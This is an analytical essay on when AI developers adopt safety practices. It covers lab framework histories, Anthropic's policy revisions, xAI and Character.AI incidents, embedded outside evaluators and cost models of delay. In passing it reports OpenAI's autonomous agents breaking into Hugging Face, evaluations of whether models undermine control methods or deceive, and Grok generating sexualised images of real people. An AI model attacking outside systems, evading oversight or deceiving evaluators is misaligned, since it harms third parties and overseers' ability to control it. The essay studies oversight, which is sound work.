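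Much of this very large gap comes from how Mumtaz and colleagues defined compliance. They judged the monitoring duty partly by how the incident came to light, so a company that caught its own failure was very likely to pass. Companies caught their own failures in only 24 incidents. They also note that companies with monitoring may be better run in general. The database contains only systems that failed, so it can't show how many monitored systems ran for years without trouble.

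*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on whether they had kept the safety promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. Scores ranged from 13.3 to 83.3 percent. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, but this may be because companies that already keep most of a promise have the least reason to hesitate before signing it. The scores also measure safety practices, which may or may not have prevented any harm.

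### The study that would answer the question

Researchers could already do parts of a better study. In *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools?*, Impink and Wright (2025) compared matched startups that did and did not use generative AI to develop their products. Users raised 15 percent less money overall, but those that aimed at broad markets and adopted within six months of the tools' release raised 30 percent more. Researchers can therefore link the timing of adoption to later results, at least when startups adopt a commercial tool and the result measured is funding.

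Researchers would first choose a specific safety practice, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release. They would date each startup's adoption from its first test that could have delayed a launch. They would then match each early adopter with a late one of similar age, size, product and funding, and include startups that later closed.

Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, so the study also needs something outside the firms' control that determines which ones start early. Suppose a new law requires every AI product released from January 2029 to be tested before launch, but gives products already on sale until January 2031 to comply. A startup that launches in February 2029 has to test before launch, while one that launched in November 2028 can wait until January 2031. If the launch dates differ only by chance, the two startups should otherwise be alike.

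Incidents in 2029 and 2030 would show the harm done while the late group had no tests. From 2031 both groups would test, and any remaining difference would show whether a late start does lasting damage, as path dependence predicts. The researchers could also compare what each group spent on compliance. Some careless startups would probably rush to launch before the deadline, so the researchers would need to check for a spike in launches in December 2028. The result would also apply to adoption under legal pressure, which helped less in the hospitals than voluntary adoption did.

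The study has to be large because incidents are rare. Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares of early and late adopters that have an incident during the study. The number of firms needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 5 and 10 percent,

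n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 431

so the study needs about 430 firms in each group. With the 93 startups that had principles and the 67 others in the survey by Bessen and colleagues, the chance of detecting the same difference would be only about 20 percent.

| Outcome | Early adopters | Late adopters | Firms needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing a demanding outside test | 20% | 40% | about 80 |
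| Having any serious incident | 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| The same, if 28.5% of incidents can't be traced to a firm | 3.6% | 7.2% | about 620 |
| Having a rarer kind of incident | 1% | 2% | about 2,310 |

The rates in the table are illustrative. The allowance for untraceable incidents comes from *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which reports that both the developer and the deployer are known in 71.5 percent of the AI Incident Database's cases. The last row is plausible, since the hospitals had roughly two breaches per hundred hospitals a year.

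A survey would be unlikely to reach enough startups. At the 8 percent response rate Impink obtained, researchers would have to contact more than 10,000 firms to get 860 responses, but Bessen and colleagues found only 4,956 AI startups that met their criteria. Researchers would have to use public records or reports that companies are legally required to make.

Reported incidents have another flaw as a measure. A startup that monitors its product will notice failures that a careless one misses, so early adopters could look worse. Researchers could avoid this by running the same outside safety tests on every startup's product. Far more products would fail a demanding test than cause a public incident, so about 80 startups in each group might be enough to detect a difference.

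## Histories of AI labs: early starts, late starts and reversals

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, too few for a statistical comparison of early and late adopters. Their histories can still provide evidence against lock-in. If lock-in occurs, labs that adopt a practice early should keep it, because later work builds on it. Labs that adopt it late should need more resources to do so and end up with a weaker version.

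### Six labs by date

The safety framework is the practice whose adoption is easiest to date, because developers publish it. Most of the dates below come from the labs' own announcements. Each lab's lag is the number of months between its first widely used model and its first framework.

| Lab | Founded | First widely used model | First framework | Lag | Early outside testing | A later revision |
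|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | December 2023 | 13 | GPT-4, before March 2023 | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 | Claude, early 2023 | July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Bard, March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 | Gemini, December 2023 | September 2025 |
| Meta | 2004 (AI lab 2013) | Llama 2, July 2023 | February 2025 | 19 | Llama 2, July 2023 | By June 2026 |
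| xAI | 2023 | Grok, November 2023 | August 2025 (draft in February) | 21 | No clear date | By June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | R1, January 2025 | None by June 2026 | Over 17 | None announced | None |

The lag between a lab's first model release and its safety framework depends heavily on which model counts as the first. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, 42 months before it published its framework. Google's lag is 14 months if counted from the Bard chatbot, but 5 months if counted from Gemini.

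No lab had a safety framework before September 2023, so labs with older products were almost bound to have a long lag between releasing a product and adopting a framework. Counting from that month instead, OpenAI took 3 months, Google DeepMind 8, Meta 17 and xAI 23. Meta and xAI had both promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published a week before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft on the day it opened. A deadline with no penalty was evidently enough to get two late starters to write something down. This is only weak evidence against lock-in, because writing a document takes little effort.

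### OpenAI's promises

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, and it adopted safety practices early by the standards of the time. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. (OpenAI uses the term for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, for about nine months because it feared misuse. It spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

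In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led the team, and OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. That November the board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it.

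Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI replied that it was spreading the work across its research groups, and Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI never said how much of the pledge was due in the first year, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far it fell short.

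OpenAI's compute pledge should have become easier to keep over time. It covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. If its total had tripled within a year, the whole pledge would have taken less than 7 percent of it. Under lock-in, the burden would have grown with delay. A more likely explanation for the shortfall is that product teams wanted every chip the safety team used.

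OpenAI's framework has changed too. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower in each of four categories. In April 2025 it stopped tracking one of these, persuasion. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do this only if it first confirmed that the danger had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, and kept its own safeguards at a more protective level.

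Some of OpenAI's safeguards became stronger in the same period. In September 2024 it gave a committee of its board the power to delay a release over safety concerns. The committee kept this power when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Most ethics staff in large companies lack this authority to stop a release. Below the board, however, leaders can still overrule OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares the safety practices of nine companies.

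### Anthropic's scaling policy

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. Starting a new company let them choose its staff, data and legal structure freely instead of inheriting OpenAI's. They created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it until the following March. It later said this was partly to avoid speeding up an AI race.

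In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which consisted of if-then rules. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" whenever safeguards fall behind.

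Anthropic keeps a dated list of every version and explains most of the changes. The table sorts the main ones by direction.

| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on abilities and safeguards | Full testing every six months instead of three; general requirements replace fixed tests and a fixed safety margin |
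| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap, outside review in some cases | The promise to hold back dangerous models whatever rivals do |
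| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Nothing |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public risk report | Full reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance; a narrower threshold for automated research |

Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mostly clarified definitions. (In 3.1 Anthropic also spelled out that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.)

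Barkett and colleagues judge such revisions by whether they follow new safety information or competitors' moves. Version 2.0 looks mostly like learning. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, and it concluded that a three-month cycle made teams rush. Version 2.2 is harder to classify. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. That may be right, but the timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not have met the original standard.

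The July 2026 change to the research threshold is technical but important. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI. If an ordinary year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 9², or 81. Under version 3.4, the overall pace of progress has to speed up. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace the same, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, on the grounds that a steady pace gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

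Anthropic reversed course in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

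Anthropic (2026) mainly argued that pausing is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that some of its original hopes had failed. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had acted slowly. Finally, one company might be unable to implement the safeguards for the highest levels alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 security was not yet achievable. Anthropic could have defined those levels so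 that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

These are serious reasons, and the trouble with tests is new information, which Barkett and colleagues would count as learning. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that rivals might not follow it. It also writes that the situation it fears, pausing while careless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had let such rivals get ahead.

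Anthropic still promises to delay if it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, but only when it has a clear lead or when every rival with an equally capable model has made such an argument. In a close race with one careless rival, which may well be the most likely case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

Critics and defenders disagree about what Anthropic's old policy had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its writer's personal views in support of the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that people easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was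 binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and that it had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient. He also credits the policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

### xAI and Grok

xAI did not adopt safety practices early, even though it started with no old code or customers and its founder, Elon Musk, had warned about AI for years. This suggests that old systems and habits are not the main cause of late adoption. Musk founded the company in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It released its chatbot, Grok, on the social network X eight months later.

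xAI's draft framework of February 2025 covered only future models. The company promised a revised version within three months but took six. In July, before the revision came out, it released Grok 4 without the safety documentation that other leading labs usually publish, and added it about six weeks later.

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, have staff review every change to them and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed this on an update that had been active for 16 hours and included an instruction not to worry about offending people.

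Around New Year 2026, users had Grok edit photographs of women, and some of children, to remove their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked such edits of real people for everyone. Regulators in several countries opened investigations.

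xAI made each repair within days or weeks of a public outcry. Removing an instruction or blocking a type of image edit did not require rebuilding the model, so the cost of a retrofit can't explain why the protection was missing. The incidents led to patches but apparently not to a stronger safety organisation. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. If that is correct, xAI has published a framework without adopting one.

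### Character.AI and its younger users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built. They founded Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters, and opened it to the public in September 2022. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of the characters. His mother sued the company that October.

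As the lawsuit became public, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line, a reminder after an hour of use, and changes to the model for minors. In December 2024, days after two Texas families also sued, it described a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. It added reports for parents in March 2025. In October 2025, after more lawsuits and questions from regulators, it said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. These steps came 25, 27, 30 and 38 months after the public launch. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle several families' cases on undisclosed terms.

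A pop-up with a telephone number is about as easy to add in the third year as in the first. The ban on open-ended chat for minors was harder to introduce late, because teenagers had grown attached to their characters. Character.AI apologised to them and phased the ban in, starting with a limit of two hours a day. If it had kept minors out from the start, none of them would have had a companion to lose. Of the four histories, this is the clearest case of a safety measure becoming harder with delay. The company still went ahead with the ban, and said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

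It is also hard to tell what caused the change of course. Shazeer and De Freitas had returned to Google in August 2024, two months before the first of these measures, so new leadership may have mattered as well as the lawsuits.

### Whether early starters keep their practices

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

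On this evidence, the first prediction fails for promises but does better for practices already in operation. Anthropic has run the ASL-3 filters against chemical and biological weapons since May 2025 and says it will maintain or improve them. OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4, and the institute's reviewers now rate its risk assessment as the broadest. Engineers build later systems around a working filter, and customers get used to it. Few things depend this way on a promise to pause at some future date, so self-reinforcement gives little reason to expect it to last. The main exception is people who joined or trusted a company because of the promise, and they are among those who objected most strongly to version 3.0.

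### Whether late starters end up with weaker ones

For the 2026 index, seven outside experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and other evidence up to 3 June 2026, plus a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. The table shows the results beside the lags.

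| Lab | Lag in months | Grade for framework | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 13 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 14 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 19 | C− | D | D+ |
| xAI | 21 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | D | F |

Among the five labs that have frameworks, a longer lag always went with a lower grade. If lag and grade were unrelated, the chance of this ordering would be 1 in 120.

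The pattern is fragile, however. Suppose the count for OpenAI starts with GPT-3, which moves it from the second-shortest lag to the longest. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, then falls from 1 to

1 − (6 × 12) / (5 × 24) = 0.4

where 12 is the sum of the squared differences between the labs' positions in the two rankings. With only five labs, a correlation of 0.4 could easily be chance.

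The labs are not independent cases either. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks within months of Anthropic's. A company whose leaders care about safety will probably write a framework sooner and write a better one, which would produce the same pattern without any lock-in. Character.AI, a possible seventh case, is well known only because of deaths and lawsuits, so adding it can't show how often late starters cause harm or how many quietly caught up.

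The grades are also limited because the institute has to take companies' statements as true and can't separate poor practice from poor disclosure. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this, so the grades largely omit the measures that take longest to put in place. The institute also campaigns, and it gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. Both count towards the grade for information sharing, so they do not affect the framework grades.

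Meta and xAI both started late, publishing their first documents a week apart. Between the last two editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth despite two decades of old systems and habits, helped by a fuller framework. xAI, which was founded in 2023, fell from fourth to seventh and for the first time did not answer the survey. Their late starts did not determine where they ended up, at least over some months.

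### Whether late starters pay more

No lab has published what its safeguards cost or would have cost at another time. Anthropic says only that it put ASL-3 in place at "reasonable costs", and Character.AI's settlements are confidential. The large sums that are public relate to alleged harm or unlawful conduct, such as the $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety on its platforms. Even those sums do not match the order in which labs adopted frameworks, since Anthropic, which had the earliest, agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. The third prediction therefore remains untested for AI labs.

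### Outsiders inside the labs

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside assessors work inside the company. Both had used outside testers since early 2023, but usually briefly and with limited access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an earlier forum post, argued that labs hardly used them. Someone from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, commented on the post that it would like to test models before release, but that each lab had to decide whether to arrange this.

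Outside evaluators gained wider access in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Future of Life Institute still concluded that July that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI, the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, said it had completed them only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

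By the start of August the press had reported an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give METR such access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it did this because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, some of which is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. The company now also works with SecureBio.

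OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them, during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

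In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said that this falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but also thought the programme did not meet the pledge.

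Anthropic's arrangement is broader, but it still limits what evaluators can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. METR could also disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

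The two labs started from different positions but adopted this practice at almost the same time, 43 months after Claude's release and 48 months after ChatGPT's. Each took only one to two months to go from a public promise to a first arrangement. Evaluators had fewer staff in 2023, which may explain some of the wait, but a measure that takes two months to set up was probably feasible well before 2026. The changes that year were a public scare in the summer and, for OpenAI, a rival's promise in September. OpenAI's arrangements could lapse as quickly as they were set up. If Apollo's four-month arrangement began in November, it will end in March 2027, and OpenAI will then have to decide whether to renew it.

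## Why developers wait, and what ends the waiting

Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for assessors to work inside their companies so quickly that lock-in was probably not what had held them back until 2026. A developer may wait because it expects better methods soon, or because it doubts that it will survive long enough to need the practice. It may also wait because other people would bear most of the harm, or because a rival could profit from any delay to a launch. A small model helps show how much each of these reasons can explain.

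### The firm's own calculation

Suppose a startup can adopt a safety practice now for $1 million. It can also wait three years and adopt the practice only if it turns out to need it, but by then the price will be $3 million. The startup discounts future costs at 20 percent a year, compounded continuously, so a dollar due in three years counts as e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55 dollars today. If p is the chance that it will need the practice, the expected cost of waiting, in millions of today's dollars, is

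p × 3 × e^(−0.2 × 3) ≈ 1.65p

At p = 0.3, waiting costs about $0.49 million, so the firm waits. At p = 0.7, it costs about $1.15 million, so the firm adopts now. Waiting and adopting now cost the same when p is about 0.61.

A firm with p = 0.3 should adopt early only if adopting late would take more than about 6 times the resources, since 1 / (0.3 × 0.55) ≈ 6. Few of the retrofits with usable figures clearly exceed that ratio. In the software projects that Menzies and colleagues studied, median fix times rose at most threefold. Repeating a model's pretraining just to filter its data would easily exceed the ratio, but a developer can usually avoid this by filtering the data for its next model instead.

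The chance p is the firm's chance of surviving multiplied by the chance that a surviving firm needs the practice. If three quarters of surviving firms will need it, p is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 for a startup with a 40 percent chance of lasting three years, and about 0.7 for an established company with a 93 percent chance. The startup waits and the established company adopts, even though they face the same danger and prices.

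The prospect of better tools makes waiting more attractive. If there is an even chance that the late price will fall to $1 million, the average late price is $2 million. Waiting then costs the established company only 0.7 × 0.55 × 2 ≈ $0.77 million, so it waits too. Tools do improve in practice. For example, Meta now labels data with language models that it did not have when its privacy repair began in 2019.

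But some improvements come only from using a practice. *Disruptive Timing*, an economic model of when firms switch technologies, separates a firm's own learning from progress that arrives from outside. A developer can wait for somebody else to build a better scanner, but its own staff become good at running tests only by running them.

### When other people bear the harm

Now suppose that while the firm goes without the practice, its product does an average of $0.3 million of harm a year to people who can't make it pay. Over three years, that comes to

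0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.6)) / 0.2 ≈ $0.68 million

in today's money. The table adds this to the firm's own cost of waiting. Adopting now costs $1 million in every row.

| Chance of needing the practice | Cost of waiting to the firm | Cost of waiting to everyone | Best for the firm | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.16 million | $0.84 million | Wait | Wait |
| 0.3 | $0.49 million | $1.17 million | Wait | Adopt now |
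| 0.5 | $0.82 million | $1.50 million | Wait | Adopt now |
| 0.7 | $1.15 million | $1.83 million | Adopt now | Adopt now |

For any p between about 0.20 and 0.61, the firm waits even though society would prefer it to adopt early. Making the firm pay for the harm would remove the conflict. At p = 0.3, the firm saves about $0.51 million by waiting, so it would adopt early if it had to cover three quarters of the $0.68 million.

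California lawmakers dropped safety and liability provisions from the state's AI safety law after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

### What rising costs cannot explain

A higher late price makes waiting less attractive in this model. If the late price were $9 million instead of $3 million, waiting would cost the firm with p = 0.3 about $1.48 million, and the firm would adopt now. A developer that expects an expensive retrofit therefore has a reason to start early. An explanation of late adoption based on retrofit costs also has to include why the developer did not act on those costs in advance.

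Bad luck is one possible explanation. Suppose the firm with p = 0.3 waits, the need arises, and going without the practice will now cost it $2 million. It would have paid the original $1 million, but it won't pay $3 million now to avoid a $2 million loss. The firm is locked in, although waiting was sensible at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence.

A late starter may also keep waiting because the cost of the retrofit has stopped rising. If it costs $3 million this year and will still cost $3 million in three years, postponing it is worth $1.35 million to the firm, even if the firm is certain to need the practice by then. This is the reverse of the usual account of lock-in, in which delay persists because it makes the change more expensive.

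The model also assumes that managers make the comparison. Many probably don't, and a firm that never makes it will adopt late even if the comparison would favor adopting early.

### Competition between developers

Competition can keep two developers waiting even when each would adopt if it had the market to itself. Suppose two developers each have p = 0.7. Adopting now delays a developer's launch, so if only one adopts, it loses $0.4 million of profit to the other. The table gives the first developer's total cost.

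| | The rival adopts now | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adopts now | $1.00 million | $1.40 million |
| The developer waits | $0.75 million | $1.15 million |

Waiting is $0.25 million cheaper for each developer whatever its rival does, so both wait and each pays $1.15 million. Each would have paid only $1 million if both had adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. It arises only if the profit at stake is more than about $0.15 million, so competition should not stop developers from adopting a practice that barely affects launch dates.

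Leaders of AI labs describe their position in similar terms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to hold back dangerous models regardless of what rivals did.

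These statements deserve some scepticism, because a company that doesn't want to slow down can always blame its rivals. OpenAI has also shown that a lab can pause on its own. Axios reports that it paused parts of its most advanced development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In what may be the same pause, OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, and that this hurt its competitive position.

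### The case for starting late on purpose

Delay can benefit the public too if the available methods are poor. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares AI with older industries. Nuclear plant operators estimate the probability of a few specific accidents that would damage the reactor core. Drug companies measure predefined health effects. An AI developer worried about biological weapons has to estimate which steps a future model could help with, for whom and by how much, without any past cases to draw on. Karnofsky thinks mature methods could take decades to develop.

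A developer that starts too early may therefore spend money on the wrong method. The firm with p = 0.7 would save $0.15 million by adopting now, but suppose there is a chance q that the early method proves useless and the firm has to pay the full $3 million later anyway. Adopting now then costs 1 + 1.15q million dollars, so waiting is cheaper if q is above about 13 percent.

A law can make such a mistake harder to correct. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have identified dangerous models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, critics feared that a fixed threshold would become obsolete, covering routine development while missing smaller models that reached dangerous abilities through more efficient training. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues more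 broadly that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, so he prefers transparency requirements.

### Adopting early and revising

Karnofsky proposes treating safety practices like software products, which companies release in rough form and then improve. Google DeepMind called its first safety framework "exploratory", and OpenAI labelled its own a beta version. He argues that trying imperfect practices may be the fastest way to gather the evidence needed to develop better ones. On this view, a developer that waits for the science to mature slows its progress.

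In the model, if a firm that already has a team, test data and a place in the launch schedule can replace a failed method for $1 million instead of $3 million, adopting now costs 1 + 0.38q. Early adoption then remains cheaper until the chance of choosing the wrong method reaches about 40 percent. The case for starting early therefore depends on how much of the first attempt remains useful after the method is replaced. Staff and working habits usually would, but a shielded building built to the wrong specification might not.

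Karnofsky suggests judging companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have left open. When he wrote, few companies had revised anything. Anthropic has since revised its policy many times, loosening some commitments and tightening others, so frequent revision alone is a poor sign of progress. It also helps only if outsiders can see what changed. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in twelve developers' frameworks, argues that nobody can hold a company to a standard it can revise without anyone noticing. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

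He is more cautious about laws, because each amendment means another political fight. He suggests that legislators require broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a similar dilemma, in which acting too soon can entrench poor policies and acting too late leaves people exposed. They expect California's choices as it begins to apply its AI law to shape how the state manages these risks for years, so regulators can become path-dependent as well as developers.

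### Short windows for change

Research on factories and offices offers another reason firms leave known problems alone. In *Windows of Opportunity*, Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) studied how three manufacturing and service organisations adapted to new tools and systems that staff used in their work. They found that people explored and modified a technology for a relatively brief period after it arrived. Then its use became routine, and unsolved problems became part of normal practice. Further changes came in bursts, when something unexpected happened or users discovered something new.

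*Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, a companion article for managers, says that effort and attention drop sharply after the first few months of use. Staff turn to regular production and take the technology for granted.

This could explain why a firm keeps delaying a practice even when adopting it has become no harder. The engineers who meant to record the sources of their training data had a launch to prepare for, and afterwards the missing records no longer seemed like a problem. Lack of attention matters more here than the difficulty of changing, so a manager could reopen the question by setting aside time for it. Tyre and Orlikowski report that managers at several leading Japanese companies deliberately used this uneven pattern of change.

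The evidence comes from only a few organisations, which were learning to use new tools, whereas an AI developer also sells the technology it is adapting. Still, the pattern suggests that the arrival of a new base model is a practical time to reconsider safety practices, because it disrupts old routines anyway. A developer could decide in advance which practices to reconsider then. If it waits until the model has been in use for six months, proposing changes to them may seem like an interruption.

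### Incidents and customers

An incident can reopen the window for adopting a practice, and it can also raise a firm's estimate of how likely it is to need it. A firm that put this chance at 0.3 may revise it to 0.7 after a competitor's model causes serious damage. It will then adopt the practice at once, although the cost hasn't changed. Several firms may do this at the same time after learning of the same incident, which would look to outsiders as if they were following a trend.

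The repairs at xAI and the steps that Anthropic and OpenAI took in the autumn of 2026 fit this account reasonably well. If the account is right, interest will fade once routine returns. A practice is more likely to last if the developer builds it into the launch process while the incident is still fresh, because a promise to do so later may lapse when attention moves elsewhere.

Customers can have the same effect without an incident. At p = 0.3, the firm in the model would adopt now if doing so won it a contract worth just over $0.51 million in profit. Microsoft's 2002 security push came after some customers began to reconsider its web server, so buyers can matter when they notice a problem and have an alternative.

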